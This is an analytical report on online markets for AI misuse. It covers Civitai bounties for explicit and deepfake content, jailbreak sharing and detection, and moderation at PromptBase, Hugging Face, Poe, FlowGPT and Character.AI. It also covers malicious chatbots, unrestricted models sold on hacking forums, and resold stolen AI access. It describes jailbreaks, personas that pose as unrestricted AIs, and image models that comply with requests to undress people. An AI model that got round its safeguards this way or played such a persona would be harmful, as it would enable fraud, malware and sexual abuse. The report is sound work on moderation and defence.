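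Explicit requests made up 48% of the total. Their weekly share rose steadily, passed half by September 2024, and kept rising. The share was highest for video requests, at 69%. The category is broad, because a request counted as explicit if any of its example images had a Civitai rating of R or above, which includes partial nudity and graphic violence, or if its text asked for explicit material. Only 17% of requests had an image with the top rating, XXX. OpenAI's moderation software, which the researchers ran for comparison, flagged sexual content in 23% of the requests that had images. A narrower definition would give a lower share, though it might well show the same rise.

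Explicit bounty requests on Civitai paid $6.00 on average and other requests paid $5.30. Individual payments varied widely, with a standard deviation of about $10 in both groups, so the 70-cent gap is a weak incentive for anyone choosing what to make. All the bounties together paid about $27,300, or less than $2,000 a month, split almost evenly between the two groups. This is a minimum, because some requesters arranged extra payments in the comments. Even so, Civitai has raised more than $5 million from investors, so bounties can hardly matter to its finances except by attracting users.

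Requests for images or models of real people made up 6.7% of the total (323 requests). Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. Only 24 of the 323 were explicit, but this is weak evidence of what customers did with the results, since someone who obtains a LoRA of an actress's face through an innocent-looking request can use it to make explicit images at home. The count may also be too low. The language model GPT-4.1, which helped sort the requests, refused to process very explicit images, so the researchers gave it only the titles and descriptions of requests that Civitai had rated explicit.

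In four cases the requester claimed to be the person or the person's spouse. One did so only after other users had questioned the ethics of the request. The site gave the supposed spouse no way to confirm the claim.

The busiest 20% of requesters posted about 56% of the requests for content depicting real people, compared with 53% of all non-explicit requests and 49% of explicit ones. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally often and 1 when one person posts everything, was 0.45 for requests depicting real people, 0.41 for non-explicit requests and 0.37 for explicit ones. These differences are modest. Watching the busiest accounts would help moderators, but the other 80% of requesters still posted about 44% of the requests depicting real people.

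Civitai's main safeguard was a notice on the request page that only work-safe images and non-commercial use were allowed, with instructions for the person depicted to ask for removal. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the non-explicit requests for real people and on 14 of the 24 explicit ones (58.3%). Those 14 seem a more serious failure than the ten without the notice, because they asked for explicit images on pages that prohibited them. Civitai does not publish how it decides where the notice goes. If it relies on requesters to declare that they want a real person, those who want explicit images have a reason not to declare it.

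Civitai banned all bounties for real people sometime between 17 and 22 August 2024. Such requests kept appearing, and Ghosh and colleagues still found both explicit and non-explicit ones on the site when they wrote their paper. According to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), the company extended the ban to models across the whole site in May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment processors.

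### Downloads, tips and followers

Bounties are a small part of Civitai, and most makers upload models without a paid request. *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) draws on records of 87,042 models and 2.7 million images shared up to December 2023. It uses the site's own labels to compare explicit models with all others, and models of real people with all others.

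| Average per model | Explicit | Not explicit | Real person | Not a real person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
| Tips, in Buzz | 70 | 37 | 7 | 45 |

Explicit models were much more popular than the rest, and models of real people were much less popular, presumably because each appeals only to people interested in that person. This may be why some customers turned to bounties, since few makers would produce a model of an obscure person in the hope of finding an audience. Tips were worth very little in every group. Seventy Buzz costs 7 cents, and the average model of a real person earned less than one cent.

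Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, examined a later and larger set. By the end of 2024, Civitai hosted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times. Of the 100 most downloaded, 97 depicted women. Some models depicted people who were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Users tipped about 1.5 million Buzz (roughly $1,500) across all 34,439 models, or about a dollar for every 10,000 downloads.

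The models came from 2,804 accounts. Half of these had uploaded only one model, but one had uploaded 975. At the average of about four cents in tips per model, that account would have earned about $42. Its owner was either earning money elsewhere or had another reason to keep uploading.

Attention is one possible reason people make abusive content. Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom on Civitai and compared people who had shared at least three models or images. Those with at least three explicit or real-person models had a median follower count 1.5 times that of people without. For images, the ratio was six. On PageRank, a score that rises when a person's followers are themselves widely followed, the medians differed by less than 1%. Makers of abusive content therefore had more followers, but hardly more influential ones. Makers of real-person models also scored higher than people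 who shared no abusive models, even though the real-person models drew fewer downloads.

The grouping probably exaggerates the difference. The abusive group includes anyone who has shared at least three qualifying models, and a person who has shared 200 models is more likely to reach that threshold than one who has shared only three. The group therefore contains more people who post a lot, and they would tend to have more followers whatever they posted. The effect may also run the other way, since Wei and colleagues suggest that well-connected makers get more exposure for their work.

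### Does money cause circumvention?

Jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards, can flourish without payment, which suggests that money isn't the main reason people make them. Reddit and Discord, where people shared jailbreaks for free, supplied more than half of those that Shen and colleagues collected. PromptBase, where sellers earn money directly, doesn't accept them. The comparison doesn't show that payment is harmless, because PromptBase also reviews submissions, and a paid marketplace without reviewers might fill up with jailbreaks just as fast.

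People also have motives besides money. In a survey reported in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), users who had tried to jailbreak a chatbot gave three reasons about equally often: entertainment, curiosity about its limits, and getting information it had refused to give. Those are reasons to use a jailbreak, and publishing one is a further step. Research reviewed in *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) finds that reputation and the expectation of getting help in return do more than material rewards to keep people contributing to such communities. That research concerns knowledge sharing in general, but it fits a Discord server where members improve each other's prompts. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) argues that Civitai's design and community norms can make users more tolerant of abuse, which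 would also apply if nobody earned money there.

Most celebrity models on Civitai seem to have been made without a bounty. Even if each of the 323 bounties for real people had produced three models on the site, they would account for less than 3% of the celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted. Uploads of those models also jumped in August 2024, the month Civitai banned bounties for real people, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Hawkins and colleagues link the jump to Flux, a better image model released that August. Flux seems to have had a far bigger effect on supply than the ban.

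Money probably matters more to the few people who do this as a business. A maker with hundreds of paid commissions has customers to satisfy and a reason to keep working after the novelty fades. Small payments may also appeal to makers because, according to some tutorials, training a LoRA takes as little as 15 minutes. Six dollars for 15 minutes of work is decent pay in much of the world, although bounties are paid in Buzz and a competing entry may win.

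Wang and colleagues found links to outside sites, including payment pages and social media, on only 5,405 of their 23,947 listings. Some makers put such links on their profile pages instead, so how many had something to sell is uncertain, but most of these listings seem to have come from people who weren't openly asking for money. Cutting off payments would therefore mostly affect work made to order and the people who sell it regularly, and would affect hobbyists much less.

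None of these studies can show what payment caused. Ghosh and colleagues had no similar site without bounties for comparison, and they could not know what the winners would have made unpaid. The share of explicit requests may have grown because bounties encouraged them, because more people interested in explicit images joined Civitai, or because other customers lost interest. The August 2024 ban offers a better test, since it applied to paid requests for real people but not to the free models. Some of those requests continued, so a researcher would first have to check how far they fell. Flux also complicates the comparison, but the researcher could partly correct for it by counting only models built on the older Stable Diffusion and checking whether real-person models became a smaller share of them after the ban.

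## How listings are checked before publication

PromptBase checks every prompt before it goes on sale, much as Apple, Google and OpenAI review submissions to their own stores. PromptBase's guidelines list 20 reasons for declining a prompt, 17 of which concern quality, originality or proof that the seller made it. The other three cover unsafe prompts, prompts that get round a model maker's rules, and adult prompts.

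A seller submits the template, some sample outputs and a "test prompt", which is the template with its blanks filled in. Staff use the test prompt for the test run. For some models, the seller must also supply a link showing the same text and output in the same version of the model, as proof that the seller made them. The image generator Midjourney often blocks such links when its filter flags a word in the prompt as unsuitable, which can also delay a sale on PromptBase.

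The test run protects buyers from prompts that don't do what the seller promised, and the software comparison with existing listings protects sellers from copycats. Outsiders, such as the person who receives a fraudulent text message, depend on the rules about unsafe and rule-breaking prompts. The rule on unsafe prompts is partly for buyers too. It covers prompts that promote illegal activity and also chatbots that give medical advice, because many PromptBase users are beginners who might trust the answers. The ban on getting round a model maker's rules covers jailbreaks, but it protects outsiders only as far as those rules do.

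The test run covers a single case, and the seller chooses it. This is a reasonable way to check that a poster template makes posters. But to protect people other than the buyer and seller, a reviewer would need to know the most harmful thing a buyer could enter in the template's blank.

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of PromptBase's review. A researcher could run a partial test cheaply by buying a random sample of 300 prompts, which would cost between $900 and $9,000 at the site's prices. If none of them were jailbreaks, the share of jailbreaks on the site would very probably be below 1%. The sample would not show how many jailbreaks the reviewers had rejected, but PromptBase could show this by publishing the number of prompts it declines for each reason.

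The review workload looks manageable. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* puts the catalogue at more than 310,000 prompts in September 2026, an average of about 200 new listings a day since the site opened. Three full-time reviewers could check that many at five minutes each, and a few more could check the submissions that fail.

### Why the text is not enough

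A filter that scans for harmful material can miss a jailbreak, because people who share jailbreaks tend to leave a blank where the harmful request would go. Of the 938 general-purpose jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues confirmed in the 2023 collection of shared prompts, 866 (92%) contained no harmful request.

Reviewers can also miss the potential for misuse in ordinary templates. For example, a bank's service desk and someone impersonating the bank could both use a prompt that writes a polite message from a named company asking a customer to confirm some detail. The prompt doesn't bypass any safeguards, and a reviewer who tested it with the seller's example would see a competent customer service message.

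Few jailbreaks work reliably on every model, so a prompt that fails on the reviewer's model may still work on the buyer's.

An image-editing prompt may be harmful because of the picture a user uploads, which the reviewer never sees. In *Unmoderated by Design*, an audit for the research group AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) asked nine popular image-editing models in plain words to undress the person in a picture, and seven did. The picture was AI-generated to avoid harming anyone. The same request to those seven models could do more or less harm depending on whether the user uploads a picture of an invented person, a consenting adult or a classmate.

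### Reading, running and watching

A platform can read a prompt, run it on a model, or watch what people do with it after publication.

Reading a listed prompt is the cheapest check. A five-minute review by a person costs about $1.25 at the wage assumed earlier, and a software check costs almost nothing. OpenAI's *Moderation* page describes a free classifier for text and images, but it looks for harmful content, so it works better on a model's answers than on a jailbreak whose blank hasn't been filled in. Piet and colleagues compared detectors built for jailbreaks, each set to flag 1% of ordinary messages by mistake. Meta's PromptGuard missed 13.1% of jailbreaks, while the researchers' own detector missed 2.0% without retraining and 0.2% with it.

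A prompt platform should expect more false alarms than the test produced. The ordinary messages in the test came from chatbot conversations. Piet and colleagues discarded the ordinary prompts collected from prompt-sharing sites because most were role-play or world-building and did not represent normal chatbot use. On a site like FlowGPT, role-play is normal use, and long instructions to stay in character look much more like a jailbreak than a homework question does. The data are also from 2023.

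To test the second approach, Piet and colleagues took each prompt that had drawn a harmful answer and replaced its request in turn with ten known harmful ones, each for a different kind of harm. They counted the prompt as a jailbreak if the answers covered at least five kinds of harm. With false alarms again at 1%, this missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer and 18.5% of all attempted jailbreaks. It did much better than the text detector on unfamiliar material, catching 51% and 79% of the two kinds of machine-generated attack that the detector had mostly missed.

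Testing a prompt this way misses jailbreaks written for a single purpose, since they ignore the substituted request, and jailbreaks that fail on the test model but work on another. The researchers considered the test too expensive to run on every message sent to a large chatbot. A marketplace can test each listing once instead of each use, so 200 listings a day would need only 2,000 requests. It would probably need the model maker's permission, though, because sending harmful requests usually breaks the terms of use.

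Monitoring how a tool is used after publication can reveal misuse that both of the other checks would miss. Bouchaud and Semenzin published image-editing demos on Hugging Face and recorded what people typed over one week. The demos would have looked like ordinary photo editors to a reviewer, with nothing to suggest adult use, and they returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 distinct requests, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise someone in the uploaded image. In 6.7% of the sexual requests, that person was a minor.

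The 73% may be somewhat too high. Users who got an error may have reworded their request and tried again, and each rewording would count as another request. An AI model also sorted the requests, although the researchers checked some of its work by hand. But even half that share would be alarming for a tool with no adult branding.

| Check | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | Almost nothing by software, about $1.25 by a person | Harm that depends on the buyer's request, picture or model |
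| Running it on a model | Several model requests per listing, and someone or something to judge the answers | Single-purpose jailbreaks; prompts that work only on other models or later versions |
| Watching later use | Continues as long as the listing is live, and intrudes on users' privacy | Anything people do elsewhere; harm done before anyone notices |

A site that only lists prompts can't watch their use, so it has to rely on the first two checks and on complaints.

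### When most flags are wrong

Suppose a site has 100,000 listings, of which 4.6% are jailbreaks (FlowGPT's share in the 2023 data), and uses a filter that catches 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 5% of everything else. The filter would flag 4,140 of the 4,600 jailbreaks and 4,770 of the 95,400 harmless prompts. Only 46% of the flagged listings would be jailbreaks, even though the filter would classify about 95% of all listings correctly.

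This happens because harmless prompts are so much more common that a small error rate among them outweighs a high success rate among jailbreaks. If $p$ is the share of listings that are jailbreaks, $c$ the share of jailbreaks the filter catches, and $f$ the share of harmless prompts it wrongly flags, then

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{pc}{pc + (1-p)f}$$

The 4.6% share is probably too high for general-purpose jailbreaks, since many of FlowGPT's tags seem to have marked adult role-play. The table therefore also includes a site with a third of that share and one with 0.6%, about the share found on AIPRM. The filter catches 90% of jailbreaks in every case.

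| Jailbreaks among 100,000 listings | Correct flags | Wrong flags at a 5% error rate | Share right | Wrong flags at a 1% error rate | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,600 | 4,140 | 4,770 | 46% | 954 | 81% |
| 1,500 | 1,350 | 4,925 | 22% | 985 | 58% |
| 600 | 540 | 4,970 | 10% | 994 | 35% |

On a site with few jailbreaks, most of the prompts a filter flags will be harmless, even if it wrongly flags only one harmless prompt in a hundred. Catching more of the jailbreaks would hardly help. In the top row, at the 5% error rate, catching all of them instead of 90% would raise the share of correct flags only from 46% to 49%.

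A filter like this is still very useful for deciding what people should read. Reviewers would have 8,910 prompts to check instead of 100,000, at a cost of about $11,100 instead of $125,000. Finding each jailbreak would cost $2.69, compared with $27 if staff read everything. By the previous section's calculation, the expected penalty needed to justify looking for a harmful prompt that would sell twice falls from about $29 to $4.69. However, the filter would miss 460 jailbreaks, and no reviewer would see them.

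The site could shorten the queue further by running the flagged prompts on a model. If that test caught 81.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, as in Piet and colleagues' results, about 3,400 prompts would remain and nearly all would be jailbreaks. But another 770 jailbreaks would get through. The estimate is also optimistic, because a harmless prompt that one check wrongly flags is more likely than average to be wrongly flagged by the other. It would be safer to use the test only to decide which flagged prompts people read first.

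Without human review, the site would refuse 4,770 harmless prompts and leave their authors to appeal. If 30% of them did, along with 10% of those whose prompts really were jailbreaks, the site would receive 1,431 justified appeals and 414 unjustified ones. Staff who sided with the filter by default would decide more than three-quarters of these appeals wrongly. Another 3,339 harmless prompts would stay off the site because their authors didn't appeal. Appeals are therefore a poor substitute for having a person check a prompt before the site refuses it.

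The mistakes would also affect some people more than others. Some of the harmless messages that Piet and colleagues' system wrongly flagged contained words such as "wound" or "abuse", which nurses and crime novelists use more than most people. PromptBase invites sellers to dispute a refusal if they think it has misjudged a prompt as adult or mass-produced by AI. Its guidelines mention no such option for prompts it considers unsafe or rule-breaking, where the judgement is harder.

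### Between publishing and refusing

When platforms are unsure about an item, they can also add a warning, ask visitors to prove their age or identity, remove the item from search results, or switch off the button that runs it. Hugging Face tried several of these measures within days in June 2022 while deciding how to handle GPT-4chan, Kilcher's model trained on far-right forum posts.

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before releasing the model on 3 June, according to the online magazine The Gradient. The company was still building a feature to restrict who could download a model. Lewis Tunstall, who worked there, later wrote that staff should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. The model went online with a written warning and a box where any visitor could try it.

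Users soon objected on the model's own page. In a discussion titled *Decision to Post*, a user named KCramer asked why Kilcher had let the model write 30,000 unfiltered posts. Delangue, the chief executive, replied that after much internal debate the company had settled on a compromise, with clear warnings but no box for trying the model on the page. A doctor who researches AI safety wanted applicants to describe their research and sign an agreement, as they do for some medical data. Another user pointed out that the box had never been the main danger, because anyone who downloaded the model could automatically generate and post far more messages.

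Staff then rushed out the access feature and applied it to GPT-4chan, and soon afterwards blocked the model completely. Gorwa and Veale report that staff had found no licence or access check that would ensure people used it only for research. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, and several had posted copies elsewhere. The restrictions could affect only people who tried to download it later, which is a good argument for holding back a doubtful item until someone has decided what to do with it.

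These measures would work differently for prompts than for models. Switching off the button that runs a model on the site is an obstacle because running the model elsewhere takes some skill and suitable hardware, but a prompt can be pasted into another chatbot in seconds. Warnings help people avoid content they don't want to see, but they don't stop people who are looking for it, and a label can also serve as a search term, as the "jailbreak" tag did on FlowGPT. An age check can keep children away from adult role-play but doesn't protect victims of fraud. Removing a jailbreak from search and rankings seems more useful, because it removes most of the help the site gives novices while still letting researchers use a direct link.

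Identity checks could do the most to prevent misuse if they happen before the visitor sees the text. Hugging Face lets uploaders require contact details from anyone who wants a model, but Gorwa and Veale note that marketplaces do not verify those details and that the requirement may be little more than "friction theatre". For Meta's Llama 2, Hugging Face instead gave access only to people whose email addresses were on a list from outside the site. An archive of jailbreaks for safety testers could work the same way. A paid marketplace already has some identifying information, since most buyers give it a card number.

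### Hugging Face's rules now

Two months after GPT-4chan, Hugging Face published a content policy with rules for comments and discussions, but it set no standards for models and instead invited public feedback on them. In June 2023 it adopted one list of restricted content for everything. The list included hate speech, which would probably have covered GPT-4chan. It also included "proxies" designed mainly to get around the original provider's restrictions, the item closest to a rule on jailbreaks. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) made consent a core value, both in what users see and in how the site's content represents people.

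Hugging Face's current policy is dated 10 April 2025. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, last captured it in October 2026. Uploaders must take "appropriate steps" beforehand to reduce the risk of people using their content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. Hugging Face staff get involved after someone reports a problem, and can ask the uploader for changes, remove the item from rankings, add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, restrict interactions, disable access or suspend the account. Visitors can click through the tag's warning. Uploaders who disagree with a decision can complain to the company or go to a certified dispute body.

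PromptBase pays people to review prompts before publication, whereas Hugging Face relies on uploaders before publication and on complaints afterwards. Scale explains much of the difference. Hugging Face hosted over 2.9 million models in July 2026, and a reviewer can learn far less about a model in five minutes than about a prompt.

Uploaders do little checking themselves. Bouchaud and Semenzin had an AI model read the code of the most-liked Hugging Face demos that produce images or video. Only 3% of the demos checked the output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded. Reading the code would miss safeguards inside the underlying models, but seven of the nine models the researchers tested carried out a request to undress someone.

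## Platforms that run the prompt and sellers that resell access

A platform that runs prompts instead of only listing them can monitor how people use them and intervene after a prompt is published. Its users just pick a custom chatbot, type a request and read the reply.

A hosted chatbot with a standing jailbreak prompt makes misuse easier because visitors don't have to find a jailbreak, check that it still works or open an account with the model maker. If a model update breaks the prompt, the creator can fix it for every visitor at once. But this misuse is also easier to stop, because deleting the chatbot stops it for everyone, while copies of a prompt can still be used after the original is deleted.

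The platform can also judge a chatbot by how often its exchanges are flagged. Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Over 1,000 exchanges, an ordinary chatbot would get about ten flags, while one used for fraud half the time would get about 455. A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, but hundreds give staff a good reason to read the chatbot's standing prompt. They would still need to check it because a chatbot for writing crime fiction might also get hundreds of flags.

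A platform that runs the prompt delivers the harmful answer itself and could have withheld it, so it can't defend itself by saying that a prompt is only text. It shares responsibility for the answer with the user who asked for it and the model maker whose model generated it. The model maker can't tell which requests came from the same chatbot unless the platform passes that on, so the platform is best placed to remove a bad chatbot. If many chatbots exploit the same weakness in the model, the model maker is best placed to fix it.

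The main objection to holding platforms responsible is privacy. Checking every exchange means scanning conversations that users believe are private, and on companion sites many of these are intimate. The objection is much weaker when a chatbot's public page already shows its purpose.

### Malicious chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT in 2023

In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) studied applications that use language models for cybercrime. They collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground markets and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of the listings advertised malicious AI services, for a total of 14 services.

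Of the study's 212 malicious applications, 198 were on public platforms, with 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT. The researchers searched both platforms for 73 keywords, which returned 749 applications, and used software to pick out the suspicious ones. They then asked those for malicious code, phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) and scam websites. They counted an application as malicious if it gave at least one usable answer in three tries.

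The 93% share on public platforms partly reflects where the researchers looked, and one usable answer in three is a lenient threshold. The first pass also used software built to detect not-safe-for-work text, which was an odd choice. But few of the 198 can have been benign, because the researchers recovered jailbreak prompts from 197 of them.

The researchers found the 198 applications with the platforms' own search tools, and any visitor could read the jailbreak prompt on 143 of them. Staff at Poe and FlowGPT could have done the same without opening private conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic also had a chance to intervene, since all but two of the applications ran on their models.

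The 73 malicious applications on FlowGPT averaged about 10,600 uses each, or some 774,000 in total, according to the site's counters. A sample of 100 popular ordinary applications averaged about 3,800. A few very popular jailbreaks could account for much of the difference, and many visitors were probably just curious.

The output was often poor. Poe's malicious applications produced code that could be compiled (turned into a working program) in only 26% of their answers to requests for code, and 5% of their phishing emails were both readable and able to pass a spam filter. They refused more than half of the requests for scam websites on ethical grounds. Most of the applications used GPT-3.5, so these results are a poor guide to what a similar chatbot could do with a current model.

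Lin and colleagues reported their findings to FlowGPT in October 2023 and to Poe in November. Poe asked for the names of the applications, but FlowGPT had not replied by the time the researchers submitted their paper. In March 2024, 87 of the 125 applications on Poe (70%) and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT (86%) were still available. Poe had therefore removed at most 38 in the four months after it asked for the names, since creators may have withdrawn some of the missing applications themselves.

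The follow-up on these applications ended there. Poe's current guidelines allow it to remove any bot that breaks a model maker's policies, but its earlier rules already banned illegal activity, so the wording of the rules was not the main problem. FlowGPT's owner has since moved into companion chat.

OpenAI stopped some underground services without targeting them. When it retired two old models with weak safeguards in January 2024, three of the nine services the researchers had obtained stopped working.

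### Characters written by users

Character.AI hosts chatbots that play characters, such as a film hero, a celebrity or an invented boyfriend. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that users can create a character with only a name and a greeting, and can add a description and further instructions. Characters are public by default. The paper cites figures of about 18 million characters and more than 20 million active users.

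Character.AI checks what creators type with a basic keyword filter meant to block slurs and profanity. The researchers nevertheless found a character described as a "pedophile" and reported it to the company, but it was still on the site several months later. This case should have been easy to handle because the problem was in the public description and the company had been told about it, though one case can't show how often the company ignores reports.

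Other cases are harder to judge from the text. Many of the romantic characters involve violence or unequal power, as much romantic fiction does. A filter strict enough to block every threatening character would also remove many harmless ones that adults enjoy. A looser filter would miss a character that turns abusive only in conversation. The researchers read 2,468 character descriptions but no conversations, so their sample shows what creators wanted, not how the characters behaved.

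They also read posts by Character.AI users on Reddit. Some complained that characters pushed sex or violence too far, while many wanted more. The users did not clearly agree on whether the company, the character's creator or the person chatting was responsible for unwanted replies. The model writes the offending line while playing a character that a user wrote, so the creator and the company can each truthfully point to the other's part in it. Only the company can see both the character and all its conversations, so it has the weakest excuse for leaving a known problem in place.

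The platform's staff can't read 18 million descriptions, but they wouldn't need to read most of them. The researchers collected data on about 5.8 million characters. Half of these, some 2.9 million, had exchanged 733 messages or fewer each, for a total of at most 2.1 billion. In a separate group of the 1,468 most popular characters, half had exchanged at least 28.8 million messages each, so those 734 characters account for more than 21 billion.

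At the $1.25 per review assumed earlier, reading all 5.8 million descriptions would cost about $7.2 million, while reading the 1,468 most popular would cost about $1,800. It makes sense to start with the popular characters, but reviewing only those would not be enough, because an obscure character can do serious harm to one person, especially a child. The company depends on complaints to find harmful characters that few people use, so it matters when a report goes unanswered.

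In October 2025 Character.AI announced plans to ban users under 18. If the age check works, the ban will protect many of the people most at risk, but the company will still have to handle reports about what its characters say to adults.

### Unrestricted chatbots by subscription

Some sellers run chatbots on their own sites and advertise them on hacking forums as unrestricted. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, September 2026) describes one that the security company Sophos examined. The forum advertisement offered three subscriptions at $35 to $75 a month, while the service's own website listed them at $22 to $47. Another service charged as little as $8, according to *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия* (Antipov, 2026), an article on the Russian site SecurityLab.

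These prices are mostly lower than in 2023, when subscriptions in the Malla study ran from about $65 to $199 a month. The products differ, so the comparison is rough. But lower prices would make sense, since anyone can now download a capable model and put a website in front of it.

The seller that Sophos examined claimed to have built its own model. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that the service ran on Qwen, a family of downloadable models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The chatbot answered harmful requests. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer, it supplied source code and an explanation. Sophos did not run the code to check whether it worked.

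A downloaded model suits this business because its maker has no control over the seller's copy. Sellers who secretly rely on a commercial model are easier to stop. Google Threat Intelligence Group's February 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes a service advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI for attacks. It actually ran on several companies' products, including Google's Gemini. Google disabled the accounts behind it on its own systems.

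### Cheap access to ordinary models

Other sellers offer the same models everyone else uses, at a fraction of the price, and the model maker doesn't know who the buyer is. The model's safeguards still apply, so the buyer may also need a jailbreak.

In *Inside the underground market for AI access*, Kirk (2026) found discounts of 70% to 90%. Kirk works for Okta, which sells protection against account theft. Some sellers use stolen accounts. Others open many accounts to collect the free credits that cloud companies offer to new customers and start-ups. One service that does this had nearly 900 active users, a figure its operators exposed by mistake.

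Google's researchers have seen discounts as high as 97% on access to AI models, according to IT之家's *黑客在暗网兜售AI模型访问权限，最低价仅有正版3%* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times interview with John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group. At that rate, a $200-a-month subscription would cost $6. Some sellers also promise a free replacement if the model maker bans the account.

Victims can lose far more than the sellers earn. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on break-ins investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. According to Muncaster's summary of the report, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (2026), some victims' accounts ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and some bills reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access. Some criminals specialise in getting into accounts, and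 others pool the access and resell it.

Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов*, reports a case in which sellers offered unlimited access for $60 while a victim received a bill of almost $1 million. The sellers would have needed around 16,000 customers at that price to earn what the victim was charged. A small resale business can therefore cause large financial losses even if none of its customers uses the model for crime.

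Many of the resellers' customers probably don't use the access for crime. Kirk thinks some are very likely people in China, where the leading American models are not available. Others may not realise they are breaking any rules, because the resellers' websites look professional. The size of this trade is therefore a poor measure of how much AI-assisted crime it supports.

Demand seems to be growing. Average underground prices for AI accounts more than doubled in 2026, according to SecurityBrief's summary of a Google report from September. This is compatible with discounts of up to 97%, because an account can double in price and still be cheap if it gives access to an expensive model.

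Resale also makes it harder for a model maker to spot a dangerous user. When a reseller spreads many customers' requests across a pool of accounts, one person's attempts at fraud may be scattered among other people's homework and programming. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) warns that such pooling can hide individual users from safety monitoring, and suggests that model makers look for signs of the pooling itself. That seems sensible, since a company can close a reseller's accounts without working out what each customer was doing.

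The options for stopping a seller depend on what is behind the service.

| What the customer gets | Who pays for the computing | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot on a downloaded model | The seller | The seller's web host or payment service, or the police |
| A chatbot on commercial models | The seller, or whoever owns the accounts | The model makers |
| A stolen account | The account's owner | The owner, the cloud company or the model maker |
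| An account with free credits | The company that gave the credits | That company or the model maker |

### Buyers who get cheated

Many underground sellers also cheat their customers. Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services they had found, two as free samples and seven by paying. One seller grew suspicious and refused to deal with them. Three of the ten sellers they paid sent nothing. Ten purchases are too few for a reliable fraud rate, but other customers on the forums reported similar experiences.

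The study's best-known financial figure comes from one of those three sellers. The researchers traced $28,325 in payments to the seller's two cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023. At the advertised price of €109 a month, that would buy about 240 months of subscription, but if the seller often took money without providing access, there were fewer real users. The payments are also hard to match to the price, although the researchers say they checked the amounts against the seller's prices. The 57 payments to one address averaged $27, well below a month's subscription, while the 27 payments to the other averaged $992. The total is better evidence of what people were willing to pay than of how much crime the service enabled.

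Other sellers deliver a different chatbot from the one they advertised. *Хакеры тоже попались на развод* (Antipov, 2026) reports on a study in which the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University found ordinary models on sale as special hacking AI for $60 to $700. (The company advertises on the site that published the article.) The researchers examined the leaked source code of one such service and found that it used a downloadable model from the French company Mistral, with an instruction to pose as an AI without restrictions. The service's answers drew on publicly available security articles, and two of its advertised functions, an automatic network scanner and a generator of self-changing viruses, did not exist.

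More than 4,000 people had registered with that service, but only about 200 had paid. Some of the rest may have been researchers or curious visitors, and some probably suspected a scam.

Buyers have few ways to tell good sellers from bad ones. In the Malla study, price did not reliably indicate quality. Code from a service that cost $120 a month compiled in 22% of tests, compared with 57% for one that cost $10. Reviews were not much more helpful. Customers had complained on discussion pages that four of the services were scams, but the sellers' listing pages carried no such warnings.

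Distrust of this kind should limit the trade. A buyer who thinks that three sellers in ten will send nothing would pay no more than $70 up front for a service worth $100 to them. Sellers with a working product therefore earn less, and some may decide to stop selling. Beginners probably lose the most, and they are also the buyers most likely to need a ready-made service.

However, distrust of sellers does little to protect the public when buyers have free alternatives. Lin and colleagues found that public jailbreak prompts could produce malicious content very similar to that of the paid services, so a cheated buyer could have used FlowGPT instead.

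Whether a seller lies about the model also matters less as ordinary models improve. The Positive Technologies study estimates that downloadable models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks in five to 13 months. A seller who passes off an ordinary model as a specially built one may therefore still deliver something dangerous.

Buyers' distrust should affect the resale of access to ordinary models least. A buyer can log in to a stolen account and see within a minute whether it works, whereas a claim about a secret hacking model is hard to check. The promise of a free replacement addresses the worry that the account will soon stop working. A reseller could still pass requests to a cheaper model than the one advertised, and an occasional user might not notice.

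### Borrowing a public platform's reputation

When buyers are wary, a seller with a working product wants to let them try it. One seller in the Malla study, who charged $90 a month, put a demo on Poe. Poe's rules prohibited it, but it stayed up from July 2023 until at least March 2024, when the researchers stopped observing it. The researchers had been in touch with Poe about malicious applications since November 2023, but they don't say whether this demo was among those they named.

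The demonstration probably made the seller more credible. Customers could test the chatbot before paying, on a well-known site with no obvious connection to crime. They may also have assumed Poe would have removed anything really dangerous or fraudulent. The seller also didn't have to build or host a demonstration site.

But a demonstration can also deter buyers. This seller's service had the worst coding results of the nine tested, with only 5% of its answers compiling. A careful customer who tried it on Poe might well have decided not to subscribe. Demonstrations help sellers most when their products work, so a platform that removes demonstrations mainly hurts the sellers who could do the most harm.

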